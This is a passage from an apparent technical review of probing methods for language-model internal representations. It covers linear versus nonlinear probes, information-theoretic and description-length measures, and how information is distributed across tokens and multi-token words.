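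Li and Subramani also compared the probes by selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random labels fixed for each word. The MLP was less selective than the linear probe, so part of its small advantage on word identity may come from memorising. Both probes had selectivity close to zero on this task. This can happen even when word identity is encoded, because a probe that recognises a word can learn its random label as easily as its dictionary form.

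### A map with movable borders

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger gap in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a grid with walls, a goal and an agent, and asked it to move the agent to the goal. They took the model's vectors at the end of the prompt, before it began reasoning, and trained probes to reconstruct the grid from them. On 11-by-11 grids, the MLP labelled 75.7% of cells correctly and the linear probe 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

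The design of the probe may explain the gap instead. The Othello probes had separate weights for each square. Here a single probe handled every cell, and its input was the model's vector $h$ with the cell's coordinates $x$ and $y$ attached. A linear probe of this kind gives each label $c$ (agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid) the score

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c.$$

The model's vector and the coordinates contribute separately, and no term multiplies them together. For a given grid, $w_c \cdot h$ is the same for every cell, so it can make "agent" a more likely label across the whole grid but can't single out the agent's cell.

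This problem is serious even in a corridor with only two cells, numbered 0 and 1. Suppose the model's vector has a single entry, $a$, the number of the agent's cell, which is as linear as an encoding can be. The probe receives $a$ and a cell number $x$, and has to decide whether the agent is in cell $x$, which is true when $a = x$. This function is the negation of exclusive-or, so a linear probe can get at most 75% of cases right, while an MLP can get all of them right.

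With five labels, a linear probe can do slightly more. The boundary between any two labels is a straight line across the grid, and the model's vector can shift that line but not rotate it. Four such lines could enclose the agent's cell in a box that moves with the agent. But all the cells beyond each side of the box would tend to get the same label, such as "wall" to the left and "open" to the right, which would make the rest of the map inaccurate. The probe also couldn't enclose the goal at the same time.

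A linear probe would therefore do badly here even if the model encoded the positions of the agent and the goal perfectly linearly. The gap of almost 37 points is evidence that the task requires multiplication, but it is hardly evidence about how the model encodes the positions. A probe with separate weights for each cell, as in the Othello studies, would be a fairer test.

The MLP's results do show that the vectors contain a rough map. Arghal and colleagues found that the MLP's most probable cells for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones, even on 15-by-15 grids. The map showed walls much less clearly. It is uncertain whether the model uses this information where the probes found it, because replacing those tokens' vectors at a single layer didn't change the model's actions.

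### A curved distance for syntax trees

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether BERT encodes syntax trees nonlinearly. An ordinary MLP would have far more weights than the structural probe, which would make a comparison unfair. They kept the probe's single matrix $B$ and changed only how it measures distance. Their most successful version used a radial basis function (RBF), which turns the original squared distance $D^2 = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$ into

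$$d^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. This new distance grows quickly at first and then levels off, so it distinguishes near words from far ones but hardly distinguishes far from very far.

On multilingual BERT, the RBF probe placed more links correctly than the linear one in all six languages tested. The score rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information nonlinearly. They also noted that the RBF resembles the formula for attention, which might explain why it helped more consistently than two other nonlinear functions.

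The formula undermines the conclusion, because $d^2$ increases whenever $D^2$ does, so both distances put the pairs of words in the same order. In "Dogs chase cats", squared distances of 1, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 0.79 and 1.26 when $\sigma = 1$. The probe's tree is the minimum spanning tree, which depends only on the order of the distances. Using the matrix from a trained RBF probe in the ordinary linear probe would therefore give the same tree as the RBF probe for every sentence.

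The improvement must then come from training, which found a better matrix with the new distance than with the old one. White and colleagues note that $d$ can never match the large distances in a tree, so training concentrates on nearby words, which are the only ones that matter for placing links. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had obtained a similar improvement by training the same matrix with a parser's loss. Both improvements show that the original training didn't find the best linear transformation for placing links, and neither requires the information to be encoded nonlinearly.

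The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the RBF probe and designed their own version. At BERT's last layer, their version placed 69.7% of links correctly, against 66.7% for a linear probe. On BERT-large, the difference was only 0.7 points.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers expect linear codes to be the rule. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in the space of its vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer a formal version. If a vector $h$ encodes the concepts $C_1$ to $C_n$, and each concept has its own fixed vector $c_i$, then

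$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

The linear representation hypothesis is a stronger claim than linear decodability, because it describes how the whole vector is composed, not just what a probe can read from it. The Othello result supports the hypothesis, which led researchers to look for a linear code after a linear probe had failed, and they found one. Nanda considers this moderate evidence and cautions that it may not carry over from a small game to language.

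Adding concept vectors can lose word order. If the concepts in "Dogs chase cats" are just the three words, "Cats chase dogs" has the same sum. Treating "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" as separate concepts would distinguish the two sentences, but it would require a separate vector for every combination of a word and a grammatical role, with nothing to connect the two vectors for "dogs".

Zhang and McCoy propose that models build these combinations systematically, using an older idea called a *tensor product representation*. Each word has a vector $f$, each role has a vector $r$, and multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a table of numbers that represents the word in that role. The tables for all the words are then added together. Suppose "dogs" is $(1, 2)$, "cats" is $(3, 1)$, the subject role is $(1, 0)$ and the object role is $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb,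 the two sentences become

$$\text{Dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is the subject and the second is the object, so the sentences no longer look the same. A linear probe can still read the subject by picking out the first column. An accurate linear probe is therefore as consistent with this account as with a list of unrelated concepts.

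Zhang and McCoy trained such representations to imitate the vectors of real networks. In small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, replacing the original vectors with the imitations still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. In large language models reading sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the imitations accounted for at least 60% of the variation in the vectors. The remaining variation, up to 40%, could reflect other structure, even though the sentences followed a fixed pattern. The proposal revises the hypothesis more than it refutes it, since the vector is still a sum of parts.

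*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) objects that a direction in a model's vectors need not be a feature that the model uses. A later layer could multiply the component along that direction by zero, and a probe on the earlier layer would still find the direction. The paper proposes looking for directions in a different set of vectors, calculated from how the network's output responds to small changes in its input.

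### Circles and curves

Other critics question whether features are single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models represent the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. They also found that models use these circles for calculations such as which day comes two days after Monday.

If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, day $k$ is at the point $(\cos(2\pi k/7), \sin(2\pi k/7))$. No single direction puts the days in order from Monday to Sunday, because any weighted sum of the two coordinates rises over one part of the week and falls over the rest. A linear probe can still identify the day perfectly by scoring each day with the dot product of that day's point and the vector being probed, since the correct day always has the highest score. It can also separate the weekend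 from the working week, because a straight line can cut off two neighbouring points. But it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday and Thursday, because any line that puts the first three on one side also puts Tuesday or Thursday there.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the circle lies in a plane, which a linear transformation can extract from the rest of the vector. The formula $h = \sum c_i$ allows any arrangement of the vectors for the seven days, including a circle. But the circles refute a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has one direction and the distance along it measures how much of the feature is present. Engels and colleagues later retitled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

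Information encoded along a curve can also become linearly readable as it passes through a model. A language model's final layer computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum, so any information that affects which of two tokens scores higher must be linearly readable by then. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve. To determine whether the next word will fit, the model combines its estimates of the space left and the word's length so that a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

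## How powerful should a probe be?

A linear probe scored 75.0% on the colours of Othello discs, and an MLP scored 98.7% from the same vectors. Researchers disagree about which kind of score is more informative about a model. Those who prefer weak probes worry that a powerful probe can learn the task itself, so its score reflects the probe's abilities more than the model's vectors. Others prefer powerful probes and argue that a weak one can miss information in the vectors.

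### What an unlimited probe would find

The trouble with powerful probes follows from the data-processing inequality. Information theory measures uncertainty about a property $T$ by its entropy $H(T)$, in bits. If past and present tense are equally common, the entropy of tense is 1 bit. The mutual information between $T$ and a text $S$ is the uncertainty that the text removes, $I(T;S) = H(T) - H(T \mid S)$. The inequality holds for any function $f$:

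$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S).$$

In other words, processing a text never adds information about $T$, and a language model is one way of processing it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that for BERT the two sides are equal, provided that no two texts give exactly the same vectors. In that case, an inverse function leads from the vectors back to the text, and applying the inequality twice gives

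$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

It is reasonable to assume that BERT gives different sentences different vectors, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. An unlimited probe would therefore do equally well on BERT's vectors and on the raw text. It would do just as well if each sentence were replaced by a unique number, an example from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). We would learn only about the language from its score, and nothing about BERT.

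This result applies to all the vectors of a text taken together. A single vector can lack information that the text contains. For example, a decoder's vector for "put" lacks the verb's tense when the word that determines it comes later. Even an unlimited probe could therefore show which tokens' vectors lack information about a property.

### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues nonetheless recommended using the most accurate probe available. Their argument starts from the probe's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. For a representation $R$ and a probe $q$, the loss is

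$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and is never negative. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For parts of speech in English, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits and the best MLP on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors must contain at least 3.38 bits, or 94% of the total. Pimentel and colleagues rejected the question of whether a probe has found the property or merely learned the task, because a probe can't reach a low loss on new text unless the information is in the vectors.

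To put such numbers in context, they introduced *control functions*, which remove something from a representation before the probe reads it. Theirs reduced each BERT vector to the identity of its word, then looked up a static vector for that word. The *gain* is the information lost in this step:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) \approx H_q(T \mid c(R)) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

With static fastText vectors, the loss for English was 0.39 bits, so BERT's gain was $0.39 - 0.23 = 0.16$ bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The estimated gain was positive in only five of 11 languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. On a task that depends more on context, labelling grammatical relations such as subject and object, the gain was positive in every language but never above about 12%.

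A true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. The negative estimates arose because the probes had limited training data and learned more easily from fastText. Even with the strongest probes in the study, the results therefore partly reflected how easy the information was to extract, which doesn't affect mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues recognised this and called for a proper definition of "ease of extraction". They noted that counting a probe's layers wouldn't be enough, since an MLP with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

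Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original worry by rearranging the same formula:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

A low loss proves that the information is present in the vectors. But one loss can be lower than another either because the vectors contain more information or because the probe fits better.

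Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the gain with selectivity, the criterion based on random labels. If both criteria use cross-entropy, the error in each is a difference between two KL terms. With perfect randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that don't involve the representation. This derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors, but in a control task each word keeps the same label wherever it appears, so a vector that identifies the word also determines its label.

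Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments give little support to the equivalence of the two criteria. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They call this high agreement because the correlations were just as low (0.06 to 0.18) when they computed a single criterion from accuracy and from cross-entropy and compared the results. But with correlations near zero, the two criteria would often select different probes.

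### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure effort along with accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each one of $K$ kinds. The *description length* is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels. Without a probe, she needs $n \log_2 K$ bits. If they both have a probe, she needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for each label, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to that label, so good predictions save bits. But getting the probe to Bob also takes bits.

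In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. She sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $q_i(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe gives to label $j$ after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

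In this example, probes on the vectors of two models, A and B, label each of 800 verbs as past or present. The table gives the made-up probability that each probe assigns to every correct label.

| Labels sent | Labels in training | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.7 | 103 |
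| 401–800 | 400 | 0.9 | 61 | 0.9 | 61 |
| Total | | | 206 | | 364 |

By the last block, both probes label verbs with 100% accuracy. But encoding the labels takes 364 bits with B's vectors and 206 with A's, because the probe needs more examples to find the pattern in B.

Voita and Titov found that probe accuracy can be misleading in ELMo. On ELMo's starting vectors, an MLP probe was 93.7% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% accurate on random labels fixed for each word, which suggests that the vectors encode the random labels better. The online code led to the opposite and more sensible conclusion, since it needed only 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random labels. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

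They also tried a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, using fewer bits for weights that needn't be precise. Training then removes units that take more bits to send than they save. Each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The probe for the real tags shrank to 33 and 49 units, and the probe for the random labels to 214 and 137. The two codes gave similar results, even though one depends on how many training examples the probe needs and the other on how many weights it needs.

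Researchers who measure description length still have to choose a kind of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. The variational code also needs a prior, a set of assumptions about which weights are likely and therefore take fewer bits to send, and a researcher could pick one that favours a particular probe. The online code needs a training procedure and block sizes.

The size of the dataset also affects the comparison. If Alice sent another 100,000 labels in the example, each with a probability of 0.9, both totals would grow by about 15,200 bits. B's total would then be 1% larger than A's, instead of 77% larger. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes fixing a target loss, chosen by the researcher, and measuring how hard it is to reach.

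Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) raise the same problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* but propose a different solution. They revise the 2020 argument, which they say didn't properly account for limited data, and plot the information a probe extracts against the number of training examples. Unlike description length, this quantity levels off as data accumulates. It can also be negative, which means the probe predicts worse than label frequencies alone. With few examples of English grammatical relations, this happened for BERT and two similar models because the probes overfitted the long vectors, while probes on fastText already predicted better than label frequencies.

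### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue against reducing accuracy and complexity to one choice of probe. They train many probes and keep those that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose that complexity runs from 0 to 1, and three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 and accuracies of 60%, 80% and 75%. The third drops out, because the second is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the steps formed by the other two, called the *hypervolume*, summarises the result:

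$$(0.6 - 0.2) \times 0.6 + (1 - 0.6) \times 0.8 = 0.56.$$

The experiments show a problem with choosing probes only for their simplicity. With the simplest linear probes, the best representation for predicting parts of speech was a *one-hot* vector, which has a separate entry for each word in the vocabulary and encodes only the word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity. These results are largely due to the task, since giving each word its usual tag is already 86% accurate in English.

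*Pareto Probing* therefore recommends harder tasks, such as predicting a whole syntax tree. On that task, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi, which had very little training data, it scored slightly lower than fastText (0.25 against 0.27).

The researcher has to decide what counts as complexity. For linear probes, the study used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. For MLPs, it used the accuracy a probe reaches on training data with shuffled labels, which shows how much the probe can memorise. These measures can disagree, and the norm also depends on the scale of the model's vectors. If all the vectors were twice as long, weights half as large would give the same predictions, and the probe would seem simpler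 even though the vectors encoded the same information in the same way. To compute the hypervolume, the researcher must also set an upper limit on complexity. Because the hypervolume reduces the comparison to a single number again, Pimentel and colleagues advise publishing the full curves with it.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach,

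$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right],$$

and the *usable information* is the reduction from the uncertainty without the representation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

If the family contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase it. The exclusive-or of two equally likely, independent bits $x$ and $y$ is a simple case:

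| Vector | Mutual information | Usable by linear probes | Usable by MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x, y)$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $(x, y, xy)$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A layer that adds the product $xy$ creates no mutual information, but it makes one bit usable by a linear probe. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes the step as making existing information more usable without adding any, so the inequality still holds for mutual information.

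Ordinary probing already estimates usable information by subtracting the probe's loss on test data from the entropy of the labels. The 3.38 bits for English parts of speech therefore estimate how much information MLPs can use. A linear probe and an MLP measure different quantities, and neither has to be the correct measure of what a model encodes. This removes much of the original dispute, but researchers still have to choose a family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes information. The structural probe, for example, tests the hypothesis that, after a linear transformation, squared distances between vectors match distances in the tree.

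### Information beyond a baseline

The same definition exposes a problem with subtracting a baseline's score. Some vectors might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on word identity might then be right 90% of the time, a probe on these vectors 30%, and a probe on both 100%. Subtracting the word-identity score gives the vectors −60 points, even though they supply all the information that word identity lacks.

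*Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, gives the baseline $B$ to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

The brackets mean that the probe receives the two vectors joined end to end, with zeros replacing the representation in the second case. The imagined vectors now score $100 - 90 = 10$ points. With probes of unlimited power, this method would give the same result as the gain from a control function, because $R$ already contains everything in $c(R)$, but a linear probe may be unable to read all of it from $R$.

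Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to compare each layer of ELMo with its starting vectors. For parts of speech, subtraction gave 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent decline under subtraction occurred because layer 2 made the word's own contribution harder to read. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, conditional probing also showed that the part-of-speech information added by context lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend across RoBERTa's layers. Conditional probing still requires the researcher to choose the baseline and the family of probes.

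### Choosing a family

The choice of probe is less arbitrary if it is based on the component of the model that takes the probed vectors as input. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that the probe should have the same form as that component, so that it measures how much information the component could use. Under this principle, the probe should be linear at the final layer, which computes weighted sums. Elsewhere, it may need to be more powerful, such as a copy of an attention component.

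*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) starts from two models that give identical outputs on every input. Their final vectors may still differ by an affine change (a linear transformation plus a constant) if the output weights compensate for it. A suitable family of probes should work equally well on both models. Linear probes pass this test because their weights can adjust for the change. Probes that also use products of up to two vector entries pass too, as do those that use products of up to three, and so on up a hierarchy of families. The test rules out a probe that can read only one particular entry, but it doesn't determine how far up the hierarchy to go. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the goal of the research should determine how powerful a probe to use. A strong probe suits a study of whether a token's vector lacks some information,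 while a study of what the next layer can easily read needs a restricted one.

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 probing studies and found that 74% used simple probes, meaning linear or shallow classifiers. Their own benchmark applies linear probes to the last layer of 59 language models. Besides the ordinary score, they report selectivity and *compression*, the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe divided by the description length with one. Compression averaged 1.9 and had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ordinary score, and they cite these results to justify using the ordinary score as the main measure. However, the correlation appears to be across datasets, with results averaged over the models. Datasets with high scores also tend to compress well, but two models could still swap ranks if description length replaced the ordinary score.

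Several newer studies, including those by Kim and Lee, Li and Subramani, and Arghal and colleagues, mainly use the simpler method of comparing a linear probe with an MLP. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information for a different purpose, to compare the representations of different models.

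## Which tokens carry the information?

A researcher also has to choose which vectors to give the probe. At a given layer, the input can be one token's vector, the average of several tokens' vectors (a *pooled* probe), or several tokens' vectors joined end to end (a *joint* probe). Comparing these probes' scores helps to locate the information, though the comparison is harder to interpret than it looks.

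### Copies, parts and movement

Researchers use the word "distributed" for three situations. Several tokens may each contain a full copy of the answer. The answer may be split across tokens, so that, for example, one token's vector records that a box held a single coin and another's records that someone took a coin out. Or the token that contains the answer may change, so that the answer is readable from one token early in the text and from another later, or from different tokens at different layers.

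| Where the answer is | Probes on single tokens | Probe on the mean | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one token | One scores high | Often lower, because the other tokens dilute the answer | About as high as the best token |
| Copied to several tokens | Several score high | As high or higher | As high or higher |
| Split among tokens | All score low | Depends on whether averaging mixes up the parts | High |
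| Moving | Different tokens score high at different points or layers | Varies | High throughout |

Noisy copies can look like parts. Suppose that three tokens each give the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right in

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%$$

of cases. A pooled or joint probe can therefore beat every single token although none of them holds just a part of the answer. This leaves T5's result on the beakers open, where averaging a description's tokens beat the best token by almost eight points. A much clearer sign of parts is that every single token scores no better than a baseline while the joint probe scores well.

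Damaging one token's vector is another way to test whether the tokens hold copies of the answer or parts of it. The damage should do little harm if the other tokens hold copies, whereas losing any one part is enough to lose the answer.

A linear joint probe on 20 token vectors of 4,096 entries each has 81,920 weights for each label, so with few training examples it may do worse than a probe on one token. It also needs texts in which corresponding tokens occupy the same positions.

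### Whether two tokens match

Suppose two tokens' vectors contain one bit each, $x$ and $y$, and all four combinations are equally likely. Suppose also that the property is whether the bits are the same, which is the negation of exclusive-or.

| Vectors read | Best linear probe | Best MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Either token alone | 50% | 50% |
| Both tokens, joined | 75% | 100% |
| Mean of the two tokens | 75% | 100% |

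Suppose two tokens each encode one random bit, and a probe must predict whether the bits match. A probe on one token can't beat guessing, because the other bit is equally likely to match or differ. The mean of the two bits is 0 or 1 when they match and 0.5 when they differ. An MLP probe on the mean can separate 0.5 from 0 and 1, but a linear probe can't, because it has only one threshold.

Where a researcher finds the information therefore depends on how they assume it is encoded. Someone who probed only single tokens would conclude that the information was absent, whereas a linear joint probe would recover part of it and an MLP would recover all of it.

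The MLP's 100% doesn't show that the model has compared the two tokens. If each bit recorded whether a noun was plural, an MLP could also score 100% on the starting vectors, before the model had processed the sentence. A joint probe's score at a given layer is therefore informative only when compared with the same probe's score on the starting vectors. A linear probe that could decode the match from a single later token would be better evidence that the model had compared the two.

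Averaging can also destroy information that a joint probe could use. For example, a linear joint probe with the score $x - y - 0.5$ can always tell whether the first bit is 1 and the second is 0. But the mean is 0.5 for both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so no probe on the mean can beat 75%, the accuracy of always answering no. Averaging loses this information because both tokens store their bit in the same vector entry. If the vectors were $(x, 0)$ and $(0, y)$, the mean would be $(x/2, y/2)$, and a probe could recover both bits.

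### What later text can change

An encoder can store a beaker's final state in the vectors of the words that first describe it, because those vectors can reflect later instructions. A decoder's vectors can't reflect later text, so a change in the beaker's state can only show up at the instruction that causes it or afterwards.

Tokens in a decoder can't attend to later tokens, so when the text changes something it described earlier, the model has to store the updated information at a later token. An encoder can store it at the earlier token because its tokens attend in both directions. Findings about where BART's or T5's encoder stores information therefore shouldn't be expected to carry over to a GPT model.

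*Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) measured this difference word by word in BERT, the original GPT (a decoder) and ELMo, which reads text in both directions. The sentences all had five words, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". For each position, Klafka and Ettinger trained a small neural network to predict a feature of another word, for example whether the subject is plural from the vector for "questioned". Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. Static word vectors scored at chance except at the word whose feature was being predicted, so above-chance accuracy at any other position had to come from context.

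Probes on GPT's vectors performed at chance on every token before the word being probed, as expected. From the subject onward, nearly every token gave almost perfect accuracy on the subject's number, gender and animacy (whether it is a living thing). The main exception was the subject noun itself, whose vector was less informative about its own animacy than the vectors for the verb and object. BERT encoded the subject's number and animacy across the whole sentence, including in the words before the noun. Accuracy on the subject's gender, however, was close to perfect at the subject but only about 75% at the other tokens.

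Proximity doesn't explain these copies, because the pattern was much the same when Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The copies do seem incomplete. When a probe picked the subject from 30 possible nouns, accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%, so the other tokens appear to carry general features of the noun more reliably than its identity.

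The study probed one token at a time, so it could detect a feature encoded in full at a single token, but not one split across several. Even if probes performed at chance on every token, a probe given two of the tokens together might have recovered the feature.

### Words in several pieces

A decoder has the same problem within a single name. After the token "Space", it can't yet add information about a tower in Seattle, because the next word might be "Jam" or "Station" instead of "Needle". The example, from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024), suggests that decoders should gather information about a name at its last token. The same applies to words split into several tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer, for instance, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

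Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify each token and its neighbours from the token's vector. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for the preceding tokens and the last token. Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues call this drop "erasure" and see it as a sign that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word.

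Erasure worked less well as a way of finding words. The researchers used it to list the sequences that Llama 2 seems to treat as units in 500 Wikipedia articles. About 45% of these sequences were multi-token words or names, but the list contained fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, though others were longer units such as "gold medalists".

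The last token also gains information. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took 10,000 English words and made nonwords by shuffling their pieces. They classified each vector in Llama 2 by the labels of its four nearest neighbours. This distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy at the last token, but only 61% at the second-to-last. They conclude that the model recognises whole words and not just common sequences of pieces. The gap is weak evidence for that, because a decoder's second-to-last vector can't reflect the final piece, which is often needed to tell whether the sequence is a word.

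Their other test is more convincing. They inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. Llama 2 wrote out the whole multi-token word in 64% of cases with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and it got 77.4% of the words right with a vector from at least one layer. So a single vector is often enough to identify the word.

This can be consistent with the erasure result, which doesn't show that the model has lost the pieces. The erasure probes were linear and tested for individual tokens. The last vector could still identify the word as a whole, in a form from which later layers can produce the pieces but a linear probe can't.

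Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how the information gets to the last token. They split words that are normally one token, so that they could compare the last piece's vector with the model's own vector for the intact word. Llama 2 reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructed "error" badly from "err" and "or". They then copied the output of one early attention component at "or" from successful words into failed words that also ended in "or". This moved the failed word's vector toward the successful word, closing 53% of the gap. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece to the last token, where the small neural network in the same layer combines it with the last piece.

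Longer words show a mixture of movement and copying. "Anticipation" and "participation" can share every piece but the first, so if the middle pieces' vectors differ between the two words, they must carry information about the first piece. Busigin and Pinter replaced these middle vectors with those from the other word in the pair. In words of five pieces, replacing all of them together lowered the last vector's similarity to the vector of the unsplit word by up to 21%. That was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing them one at a time, and for words of four pieces the ratio was 1.4. Partial copies would have this effect, because each middle token makes up for some of the damage to another. The method doesn't work for words that the tokenizer always splits, because the model has no vector for the unsplit word to compare with.

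### Spelling at the word and at the answer

When a prompt asks about a word, researchers can also probe the tokens of the question. For example, if the prompt is *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, a probe on the final token may be able to predict "t". The model might store this fact with the word, or it might work it out in response to the question. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, distinguished these two possibilities in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

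They first applied linear probes to the word's own tokens in a sentence with no question: *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* In a decoder, those tokens can reflect only the word and the two words before it, so the probe's result doesn't depend on a task. They then probed the final token of the question. From each score they subtracted a "floor", the accuracy of the best predictor given only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains, but not their order.

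Every model stored information about a word's first, last and most frequent letters at the word itself. For the last letter, probes on the word's last token scored 31.4 points above the floor on average, compared with 17.7 for probes on the mean over the word's tokens. For the first and most frequent letters, the mean worked better, as one would expect if the last token lacks some of the information about earlier tokens.

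Much of this information needs no processing by the model, since 73% of the last-letter signal was already in the starting vectors. Some of it may not reflect knowledge of spelling, because the test words were new to the probe but some of their tokens may not have been. A probe that has learned to answer "g" for the token "ing" will be right about every word that ends with that token.

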